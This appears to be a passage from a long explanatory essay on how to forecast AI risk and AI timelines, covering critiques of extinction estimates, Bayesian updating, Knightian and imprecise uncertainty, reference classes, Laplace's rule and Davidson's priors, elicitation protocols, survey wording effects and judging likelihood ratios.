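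Very small probabilities are also hard to guess because they can be arbitrarily small. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it isn't 20 billion, but has no similar knowledge to keep a guess about the chance of extinction from being far too high or far too low. Trying not to seem overconfident can make the error worse. A person who knows nothing about volcanoes might, for that reason, put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

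Breaking a forecast into steps can compound the errors in each step's estimate. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. At 70% per stage, the result would have been 12%. Silver's stages were also related, since a candidate who survives the early ones is likely to be strong in the later ones. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often multiply a similar series of guesses.

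Finally, people copy each other. If a prominent thinker says 5%, others may settle near 5%, which looks like independent agreement. Some of these errors raise estimates and others lower them, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that everyone is too pessimistic. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor soon after their essay appeared. She argued that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words are a worse way to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction, without saying by how much.

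Hickman also thinks people can use numbers to see what they disagree about. In her example, one person puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If the shutdown happens, the first person should change their mind far more than the second, who expected it.

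Hickman has the first person's estimate rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is more than Bayes' rule allows. Because this person gave the attack a 1% chance, seeing it can multiply their estimate by at most 100, to 1 in 10,000. The error is a point in favour of her method, since nobody could have found it if she had written only that the person became "more concerned".

Her best real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, news articles disagreed about whether Russia would attack. The Metaculus forecast was 34% on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28, 2022, and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. This shows that a crowd can usefully forecast an unusual event, but the question had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters could draw on a long history of wars. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics.

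Hickman's argument about track records is more relevant to extinction. She suggests putting less trust in people who dismiss AI as hype if AI progress has repeatedly surprised them. A good record of predicting AI progress is better evidence that someone can forecast extinction risk than a good record on elections. But nobody has a record of predicting whether powerful AI leads to loss of control.

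### Uncertainty is not safety

Doubting the estimates doesn't make the risk small. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology like AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that society should therefore go ahead. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have a base rate for this, but few people would conclude they had nothing to worry about. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might do wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1% either, because the items on such a list are not equally likely.

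Narayanan and Kapoor avoid Cowen's mistake. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also advise against restricting AI development because they expect restrictions to increase the risk, and that prediction has no reference class either. Their defence is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a political principle, and people who accept it can still disagree about how long to wait for proof.

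The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may have too little time to prepare if AI progress is extremely rapid, but one that prepares early may guard against something that never happens. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats a 1% chance that people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving within a decade as enough reason to prepare. A 1% chance of developing such technology is easier to defend than a 1% chance of extinction, since the technology might turn out to be harmless, and the argument requires only a rough minimum probability.

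### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Some objections would remain even if forecasters had more data. A forecaster using Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses on a list. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, it starts with no probability, and no evidence can raise it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that this is normal in science. Scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that later replaced their own, even though the evidence they had supported those theories just as well. He calls these theories "unconceived alternatives".

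A forecaster who adds up the routes to AI catastrophe or safety in the reasons XPT participants gave covers only the routes those participants could imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that people at the start of the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

The usual Bayesian answer is to reserve some probability for "something else", but that probability is hard to update. Suppose two known hypotheses have 45% each and something else has 10%, and then a result appears that had only a 1% chance under either known hypothesis. If it also had a 1% chance under something else, the 10% doesn't change. If it had a 20% chance, the 10% becomes 69%. Nobody can say which likelihood is right, because a hypothesis that nobody has described doesn't predict anything. Bayesians can still sensibly treat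 a result that is unlikely under every listed hypothesis as a signal to look for new ones, but Bayes' rule doesn't cover that search.

### Uncertainty that doesn't fit in one number

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the distinction in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. Kay and King argue that when people can't list the possible outcomes, giving a probability disguises their ignorance. Instead, they say, people should ask "what is going on here?" and look for plans that can survive surprises. AI's place in society in 2100 is a good example of a question whose possible outcomes people can't list.

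Bayesians reply that people have to act anyway, and that their actions imply something like a probability. If money is all that matters, a minister who refuses to spend $1 billion to remove a risk of $100 billion in damage is behaving as if the risk were below 1%. Forecasters can also make an uncertain question more manageable by dividing it. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg accepts that nuclear war is almost a textbook case of Knightian uncertainty, but argues that breaking the problem into pieces moves it closer to measurable risk. With AI, there is plenty of data on the pieces nearest the present, such as how fast models improve, but almost none on the most distant ones.

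The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) discusses Daniel Ellsberg's challenge, which is about choice. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks red is unlikely in the second urn should be eager to bet on black there. An insurer might also charge more to cover damage by AI agents than damage by fire, even if it put the probability of each at 5%, because it has a century of data on fires. Alexander's earlier reply was that a probability doesn't have to express how much the forecaster knows, but Ellsberg's point is that this knowledge seems to matter for what people should do.

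Some philosophers therefore represent belief with a set of probabilities instead of one. The standard way to update, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to apply Bayes' rule to every member of the set. If a forecaster adopts the XPT experts' middle range for AI extinction, 0.25% to 12%, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the range becomes 0.75% to 29%. The forecaster can thus learn from the evidence without claiming to know where in the range the truth lies.

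Evidence can also make a precise belief vague, which philosophers call dilation. A friend at an AI company knows whether an unreleased model passed a safety test, and you put the chance it passed somewhere between 10% and 90%. The friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight and tells you only that it landed heads if the model passed and tails if it failed. Your probability for heads was exactly 50%, but now it is anywhere from 10% to 90%.

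The philosopher Adam Elga raised a practical objection to using a range instead of a single probability. Suppose you think an AI bill has between a 20% and an 80% chance of passing. One bet pays $15 if it fails and costs $10 if it passes, and a second bet does the reverse. You may refuse both, since each loses money on average at one end of your range. But the two bets together guarantee a profit of $5, and anyone with a single probability would take at least one. Jake Chandler replies that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle is compatible with at least one kind of imprecise probability, and that Elga has given no good reason to insist on the stronger version. Seamus Bradley, who defends ranges, still concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

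### Testing explanations instead of rating them

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper reject assigning probabilities to theories. In their view, knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try hard to refute them. A theory that has survived severe tests is the best one available, and calling it 70% likely adds nothing. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could would already have that knowledge.

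Applied to AI, this would mean stating a belief as a claim that a result could refute, such as "AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research." Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with better models. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, that will count heavily against the claim, whether or not anyone gave it a probability.

Bayesians can agree that such tests are valuable. If a theory rules out a result completely and the result occurs, the theory's likelihood and posterior probability are both zero. A bold theory also gains more when it succeeds, because it gave a high probability to a result that rival theories made unlikely. Most results in AI are less decisive. One accepted paper might reflect a lenient reviewer. Officials must often choose between several explanations that have all survived so far, and Popper's approach doesn't give them a way to decide how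 much confidence to place in each.

His argument about future knowledge doesn't rule out forecasts of when a discovery will happen, either. In 2025 the LEAP panelists couldn't have written down a solution to any of the open Prize Problems, but they could reasonably estimate how likely AI was to help solve one by 2030.

### Changing a belief without new evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that, under Bayes' rule, evidence people already know can't support a new theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they already knew about the shift, so its probability was 1 under every hypothesis. The likelihood ratio was therefore also 1, and by Bayes'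 rule the shift should not have made them more confident in general relativity.

AI forecasters often run into this problem. Someone who has known METR's three successive doubling times (210, 185 and 135 days) for months may notice only today that they are getting shorter. That person may well bring forward their forecast for automated AI research without any new measurement. Greenblatt's numbers changed noticeably in one week for a similar reason.

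One Bayesian answer is to imagine not having seen the evidence and ask how probable it would have been. That can be hard to do honestly, especially for someone who invented the hypothesis to fit the evidence. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber suggested a better answer, treating the discovery of the connection as the new evidence. Einstein's contemporaries learned that his theory implied the shift, and the forecaster learned that three familiar numbers form a pattern. This means giving up the textbook assumption that a rational person sees every implication of their beliefs at once, but no working forecaster does that anyway. Forecasters need to record such updates, or they may count the same three numbers again at their next review.

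### Benchmark scores and remote outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasts of extinction. A forecast of next year's score on an established benchmark can draw on the trend in earlier scores, and it can soon be checked against the result. Their objections about missing frequencies and unmeasurable skill, along with Knight's objection, mostly don't apply to such a forecast.

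Unconceived alternatives also matter less for a benchmark forecast than for a forecast of extinction. An unforeseen training method could break the trend, but the score would still be between 0 and 100, so forecasters can allow for such a method by widening their range, without knowing what it would be. The Popperian objection applies to theories about why scores rise, but hardly to a forecast of the score itself. Only the problem of old evidence is as serious for a benchmark as for extinction, because it concerns how people think, however remote the outcome.

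But questions that are easy to settle can be uninformative. In 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so weak that policymakers could learn very little from it.

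### Policies that work in many futures

Sceptics would instead choose policies that do acceptably well however AI develops. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight Institute, they add better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would hinder a bioterrorist with or without AI, and help with cyber defence for schools, hospitals and power grids. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators also be able to act early and respond quickly as conditions change.

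Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cite Britain as a warning about planning for the most likely disaster. Pandemic influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. For AI, the researchers tried a method called robust decision making. They took four threats, including loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks, and used three either/or distinctions, such as intended or unintended, to generate eight kinds of scenario for each. They then rated what a government could do in each scenario without estimating how likely the scenario was.

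A "no-regret" rule ranked each capability by the share of scenarios in which it would help without backfiring badly. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under this rule and most others. Under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis, containing deployed AI systems ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as illustrations because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

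This method still involves probabilities, because counting every scenario once gives them all equal weight. Alexander objected to the same equal weighting in the list of things aliens might do. The researchers also preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same slot. A capability is a safe choice if it ranks highly under very different weights, not just when all scenarios count equally.

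Some policies also help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open model releases would promote resilience if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The costs in the following example are all invented. "Regret" is the extra cost of a policy in a given future compared with the best policy for that future.

| Policy | Cost if AI stays controllable | Cost if AI is very hard to control | Largest regret |
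|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Build defences | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Restrict development | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Building defences has the smallest maximum regret, so a government could choose it without estimating any probability. But a government that looked only at the worst possible cost would restrict development, because the worst cost of doing so is 30, compared with 40 for building defences. The choice of rule therefore affects the decision as much as a probability would.

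A Bayesian would compare expected losses instead. Building defences has the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI is very hard to control is between about 8% and 56%. Officials who can't say whether that chance is 15% or 40% would build defences either way. They would need a better estimate only if they thought the chance might be outside that range.

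## Where a starting probability can come from

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move a probability, but not where to start. The forecaster in the Prize Problem example started at 20% because that was roughly the LEAP panel's median. Someone without a panel's forecast can count similar cases, count past failures, or systematically question their own intuition. These methods often give different answers, and each can go wrong in its own way.

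### Counting similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that the frequency of an outcome among them, called the base rate, can serve as a starting probability. But most questions about AI fit several classes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) looked for classes that might indicate how long artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take to build. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

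One of his classes was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 such advances, which took a median of 75 years. He thought that, on an optimistic reading, such a field has a 50% chance of succeeding within 50 years, or about a 1 in 50 chance in the first year. Another class was notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

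If the yearly chance stayed constant, the probability of AGI within ten years of research would be 18% at the technologies' rate and 6% at the conjectures' rate. Neither class is obviously wrong, since AGI is both a technology people are trying to build and an unsolved intellectual problem. Davidson thought the technologies were the most relevant of his classes and the conjectures the least, although his data on conjectures were the best he had. The list of technologies contained only successes, and his more conservative estimate of 1 in 300 tries to correct for this selection.

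A reference class can also go out of date. Six Prize Problems were open at the start of 2026. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year for each problem, the chance of anyone solving at least one that year was about 3.5%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November. One surprise doesn't show that a base rate is wrong, but this rate was based on the work of mathematicians who didn't have capable AI, which is an obvious reason to distrust it.

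### Averaging several estimates

A forecaster who can't choose between 18% and 6% might simply average them and say 12%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root (where n is the number of estimates), and convert back:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Here the odds are about 0.224 and 0.061. Their product is 0.0137, and its square root is 0.117, which corresponds to a probability of a little over 10%. Taking the square root of the product is equivalent to averaging the log-odds.

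Taking the geometric mean of experts' odds fits well with Bayes' rule because the result is the same whether the forecaster averages or updates first. Suppose two experts give 1% and 10%, and then evidence arrives with a likelihood ratio of 3. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.2% before the evidence and 9.1% after it. With a plain average of the probabilities, the order matters. Averaging first gives 5.5%, which updates to 14.9%, while updating first gives 2.9% and 25%, which average 14.0%. There is also some evidence that the geometric mean is more accurate. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters and found it more accurate than both the plain average and the median.

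The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities instead. Suppose three experts forecast which of three AI companies will lead a ranking at the end of the year, and each gives 50% to a different company and 25% to each of the others. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives every company about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, even though one of them must lead. Forecasters can scale the figures up so that they total 100%, but then a company's probability depends on whether anyone asked about its rivals.

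Extreme estimates cause a bigger problem. If one expert says 10% and another says one in a trillion, the plain average is 5% and the geometric mean is about one in 3 million. A single careless source can pull the geometric mean down almost without limit. A reader of the essay pointed out that plain averaging has the reverse fault. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look worth buying.

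For estimates between 10% and 90%, the two methods usually differ by no more than a few points, so the choice matters little. For a question like human extinction, where experts' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, the choice of method can determine the answer. The forecaster then has to decide which experts to believe, and can't leave that decision to an averaging formula.

### Counting failures

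AI researchers have been trying to build AGI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and they haven't succeeded yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what someone who knows only a run of results like this should expect next. His example was the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far.

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, q, and that at the start all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For AGI, let each year be a trial. Imagine drawing q as a random number between 0 and 1, then drawing another such number for each year. A year succeeds if its number is below q. After n failures, q must be the lowest of the n + 1 numbers drawn so far. Next year's number is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the new order, and the year succeeds only if it takes the lowest.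 So:

chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 2)

This applies Bayes' rule, treating each value of q as a separate hypothesis. The likelihood of n failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, so each failure shifts weight towards lower values of q.

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson did this calculation but rejected the result, because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

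### Davidson's correction

Another way to read Laplace's rule is that it adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one a success and the other a failure. The forecaster then has one success in n + 2 trials. Davidson's correction keeps the one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, but adds many more imaginary failures. If p is the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first year of effort, then after n failures:

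chance of success next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300, the forecaster starts with one virtual success in 300 virtual trials. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will have been 70 real failures, and the chance of AGI in 2027 will be 1/370, or 0.27%. With p = 1/2, the formula reduces to Laplace's rule.

The chance of at least one success in the next k years is k / (1/p + n + k − 1). For 70 failed years, the two formulas give:

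| First-trial probability | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Seventy failures cut Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/72, but cut a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370. Someone who always thought AGI would be hard to build would have expected most of those failures, and so learns little from them. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. Anyone who gives a much lower probability must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

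His method has four inputs:

- **First-trial probability.** Davidson chose this from his reference classes. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and it affected the answer more than any other input.
- **Number of virtual successes.** This sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. With v virtual successes, n/v replaces n in the formula for the next year. Fifty failures lower a starting estimate of 1/100 to 1/150 if v is 1, to 1/600 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/105 if v is 10.
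- **Start date.** Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%. With 1/1000, it makes no visible difference.
- **Definition of a trial.** A trial can be a year, or a fixed percentage increase in the total research done or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which packs many trials into a few years. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power.

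In March 2021, Davidson combined these versions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible led to estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

Davidson offered the 8% as a prior, to be combined with other evidence. He compared it to the view of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on the amount of AI research and computing power, and on whether AGI existed yet. That person would not know what AI can do or how fast it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the method's short-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. By late 2026, much of the evidence that person would have missed, including the news about the Riemann hypothesis and time horizons that double every few months, pointed toward a higher probability.

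The table gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years if p is 1/300. To raise that to 50%, the missing evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 37, or nearly 16 decibans.

### Questioning your own judgment

Sometimes the only source for a prior is what a person already thinks. Karnofsky's imaginary $100 ticket is one way to estimate that belief, but it gave him a range of $20 to $80. *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests a reason for such gaps. Someone who offers to take the other side of a bet may know something the other person doesn't, so a cautious person wants better odds before agreeing.

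Comparing the event with a bet with known odds avoids this problem. Suppose the question is whether driverless cars will provide more than half of US ride-hailing trips in any year up to 2035. You can choose between a bet that pays $100 if they do and one that pays $100 if you draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. You want to win whichever bet you choose, and nobody is betting against you. You might prefer the urn if it holds 50 red balls and the bet on cars if it holds 10. If you have no preference when it holds 30, your probability is about 30%.

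Estimating a quantity or a date takes more questions. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, covers four techniques for questioning a single expert. In the bisection method, the expert names a median and then divides each half into two equally likely parts. In the tertile method, the expert divides the possible values into three equally likely ranges. In the probability method, the questioner picks the values, such as 2030 and 2040, and the expert gives a probability for each. In the roulette method, the expert spreads chips over a row of ranges. With 20 chips, each chip stands for 5%.

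A reader can combine these techniques without help. The answers below are invented:

1. Write a question that a stranger could settle, and list the evidence you have already considered. For example: in what year will driverless cars first provide more than half of US ride-hailing trips?
2. Choose the earliest and latest years you find plausible, say 2029 and 2070. Imagine hearing that the answer lies outside them, and try to explain how that happened. If the explanation comes easily, widen the range.
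3. Choose a median, the year at which you would as happily bet on "by then" as on "later or never". Say this is 2038.
4. Suppose you learn that it happened by 2038, and divide that period into two equally likely parts, say at the end of 2034. Then suppose you learn that it didn't, and do the same for the later period, say at the end of 2048.
5. You now have four ranges with a 25% chance each. If you would rather bet on one of them than on the others, move its boundaries.
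6. The next day, without looking at these answers, give the probability that it happens by 2030, by 2035 and by 2045.
7. Compare the two sets. The ranges imply about 30% by 2035. If you said 15% the next day, look for the reason before settling on a figure, and keep the gap as a measure of how firm that figure is.

The last two steps are there because people who start from probabilities and people who start from dates give very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run in late 2023 for AI Impacts. The survey asked half of them for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for its probability in 10, 20 and 50 years, or similar periods. The researchers who named years gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every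 task within 17 years, while the answers from those who gave probabilities put that point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

Groups can follow a formal protocol such as SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. The experts first make individual judgments, then discuss them and agree on a single set of probabilities with a facilitator's guidance. O'Hagan (2023) explains in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* that they aim for the view a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing the discussion. The experts can therefore agree on the probabilities without changing their own minds.

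IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", does not require members to agree. Each member researches the question and makes a private estimate. The group then compares and discusses the estimates, each member makes a second one in private, and the organiser averages them. This makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the group, but a plain average can hide a split between two camps with incompatible views of AI. In both protocols, members may discover during the discussion that they have read the question differently.

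According to SHELF's website, the framework needs only trivial changes to work with a single expert. A person working alone could write out the best case for a much higher number and for a much lower one, then ask what an impartial observer would conclude from both. But no protocol can supply knowledge that people lack. If someone knows nothing about driverless cars, even careful questioning will produce quartiles that are of very little use.

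### Borrowing a crowd's forecast

Starting from the probability given by a prediction market or a panel of forecasters is quick, and often gives a better estimate than one person's guess. But these probabilities already reflect public news, so anyone who then updates on the same news counts it twice.

Suppose a crowd gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Prize Problem, then raised it to 43% after the August result about the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who starts from 43% and applies the likelihood ratio of 3 for that result counts that result twice and ends up at 69%. To avoid this, the forecaster can update the crowd's figure from before August, or start from the later figure and not update on the August result. The forecaster should adjust the later figure only for news that has come out since, or for something the forecaster knows and the crowd doesn't.

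It isn't always clear what evidence a crowd's forecast already reflects. LEAP's spring 2026 survey on time horizons closed on May 11, three days after METR published its measurement of Mythos. Only panelists who answered in those last days could have used the measurement, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported one expert median for the whole period. A reader who uses that median as a prior and then updates on the Mythos measurement may be counting it twice, because some panelists may have already taken it into account.

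The same problem arises when a forecaster combines a crowd's estimate with their own. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two people who start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, which combines to 9 to 1, so someone who trusts both should say 10%. If the two had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. If they had read the same articles, the answer would stay at 25%, because there would be only one body of evidence. The combined answer therefore depends on where people started and how much evidence they share, and crowds rarely publish either.

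### When the wording moves the answer

A borrowed forecast also depends on the exact question people answered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast reached 50% at 2116. Since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do the work of every occupation, or nearly every one.

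The survey assigned people to these questions at random, so the gap is very unlikely to come from asking optimists one question and pessimists the other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers too, with the 50% date 122 years away for occupations and about 45 years away for tasks. Grace and colleagues note in the journal version of their paper that the gap has been more than sixty years in every survey that asked both questions.

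They don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked only about what would be feasible.

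Even when the wording of the survey question is fixed, the published dates depend on how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts had to choose a curve to fit to those points and a way to combine the curves. AI Impacts averaged probabilities, not odds.

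Some apparent effects of wording may be less serious than they look. One example is the experiment in which a new answer format cut people's estimates of extinction risk by several orders of magnitude. AI Impacts doubts in its *FAQ* that this result undermines its own survey, where the median researcher gave extinction or a similar disaster a chance of about 5%. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't, which would be odd if further thought usually led people to tiny probabilities. The FAQ still lists inconsistent answers as one of the survey's main limitations.

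In 2025 a question in LEAP's first survey led to a dispute about what its answers measured. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the question had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. Readers pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

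They also objected that even the slow scenario included a great deal of progress, and that there was no option for less. One of the report's writers replied that the phrase "best matching" covered slower futures too, and agreed that the report should have included it. The writer also defended asking about the panel's verdict, because otherwise nobody could score the answers in 2030. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the finding as the average expert's prediction that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

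The share of panelists an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it hadn't. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then predict an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. An expert who predicts a share of 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The two numbers are the same only if the expert expects the whole panel to judge correctly. Some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability anyway, so a forecaster can't safely use the 23% as a prior for rapid progress.

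## How to judge what a piece of evidence is worth

How far forecasters move a starting probability depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence. From 20%, a ratio of 1.5 leads to 27% and a ratio of 10 leads to 71%. Forecasters have to estimate this ratio themselves, and they are most likely to misjudge it just after a striking result, when it is easy to feel that the outcome was bound to happen.

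### Imagining each hypothesis

To estimate a likelihood, a forecaster supposes that one hypothesis is true, works out what else would follow, and asks how surprising the evidence would be in that world. The forecaster then does the same for the rival hypothesis. This is easy in medical examples, because the world looks almost the same whether one patient is sick or well. Imagining AI taking over AI research within two years is much harder, because the forecaster needs a rough idea of how it would happen, including which tasks companies would hand over first and what outsiders would notice six months beforehand.

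Imagining a view one rejects is even harder. A good test of a forecaster's description of the view is whether people who hold it would accept that description. Someone who can only picture the rival view as foolish will think almost every event would be unlikely if it were true, and so will treat almost every event as evidence against it.

Most hypotheses come in several versions. The likelihood under the whole hypothesis is the average over its versions, weighted by how probable each one is. For example, one view is that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit how much AI can speed up AI research. The shortage could take effect at once or only later. Suppose a forecaster considers these two versions equally probable, and thinks METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed had a 2% chance under the first and a 30% chance under the second. The likelihood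 under the view is then 16%, and after the finding the second version has about 94% of the view's remaining probability. Davidson reached a similar conclusion without using numbers. He thinks the doubling rules out the strong bottlenecks that he has seen economists predict, but not a bottleneck later on.

### Writing the answers down first

Forecasters should record their likelihoods before they see the result, because afterwards they can't easily tell what they would have expected. Greenblatt did something close to this in 2025, writing shortly before GPT-5's release that a time horizon above 6 hours would point to fast progress. The AI Futures Project also had a figure on record before METR's assessment, since Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a chance of less than 4%.

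The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much less surprised. He made only minor updates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), because AI companies had already been reporting rapid acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Anyone who had already taken Anthropic's figure into account had less to learn from METR.

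In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks people who sharply revised their views what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. It's a good question, but people can answer it reliably only before they see the result. Anyone can check Kokotajlo's surprise against his August forecast. People who say afterwards that they saw a result coming need a similar record to be credible.

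### Triggers that moved

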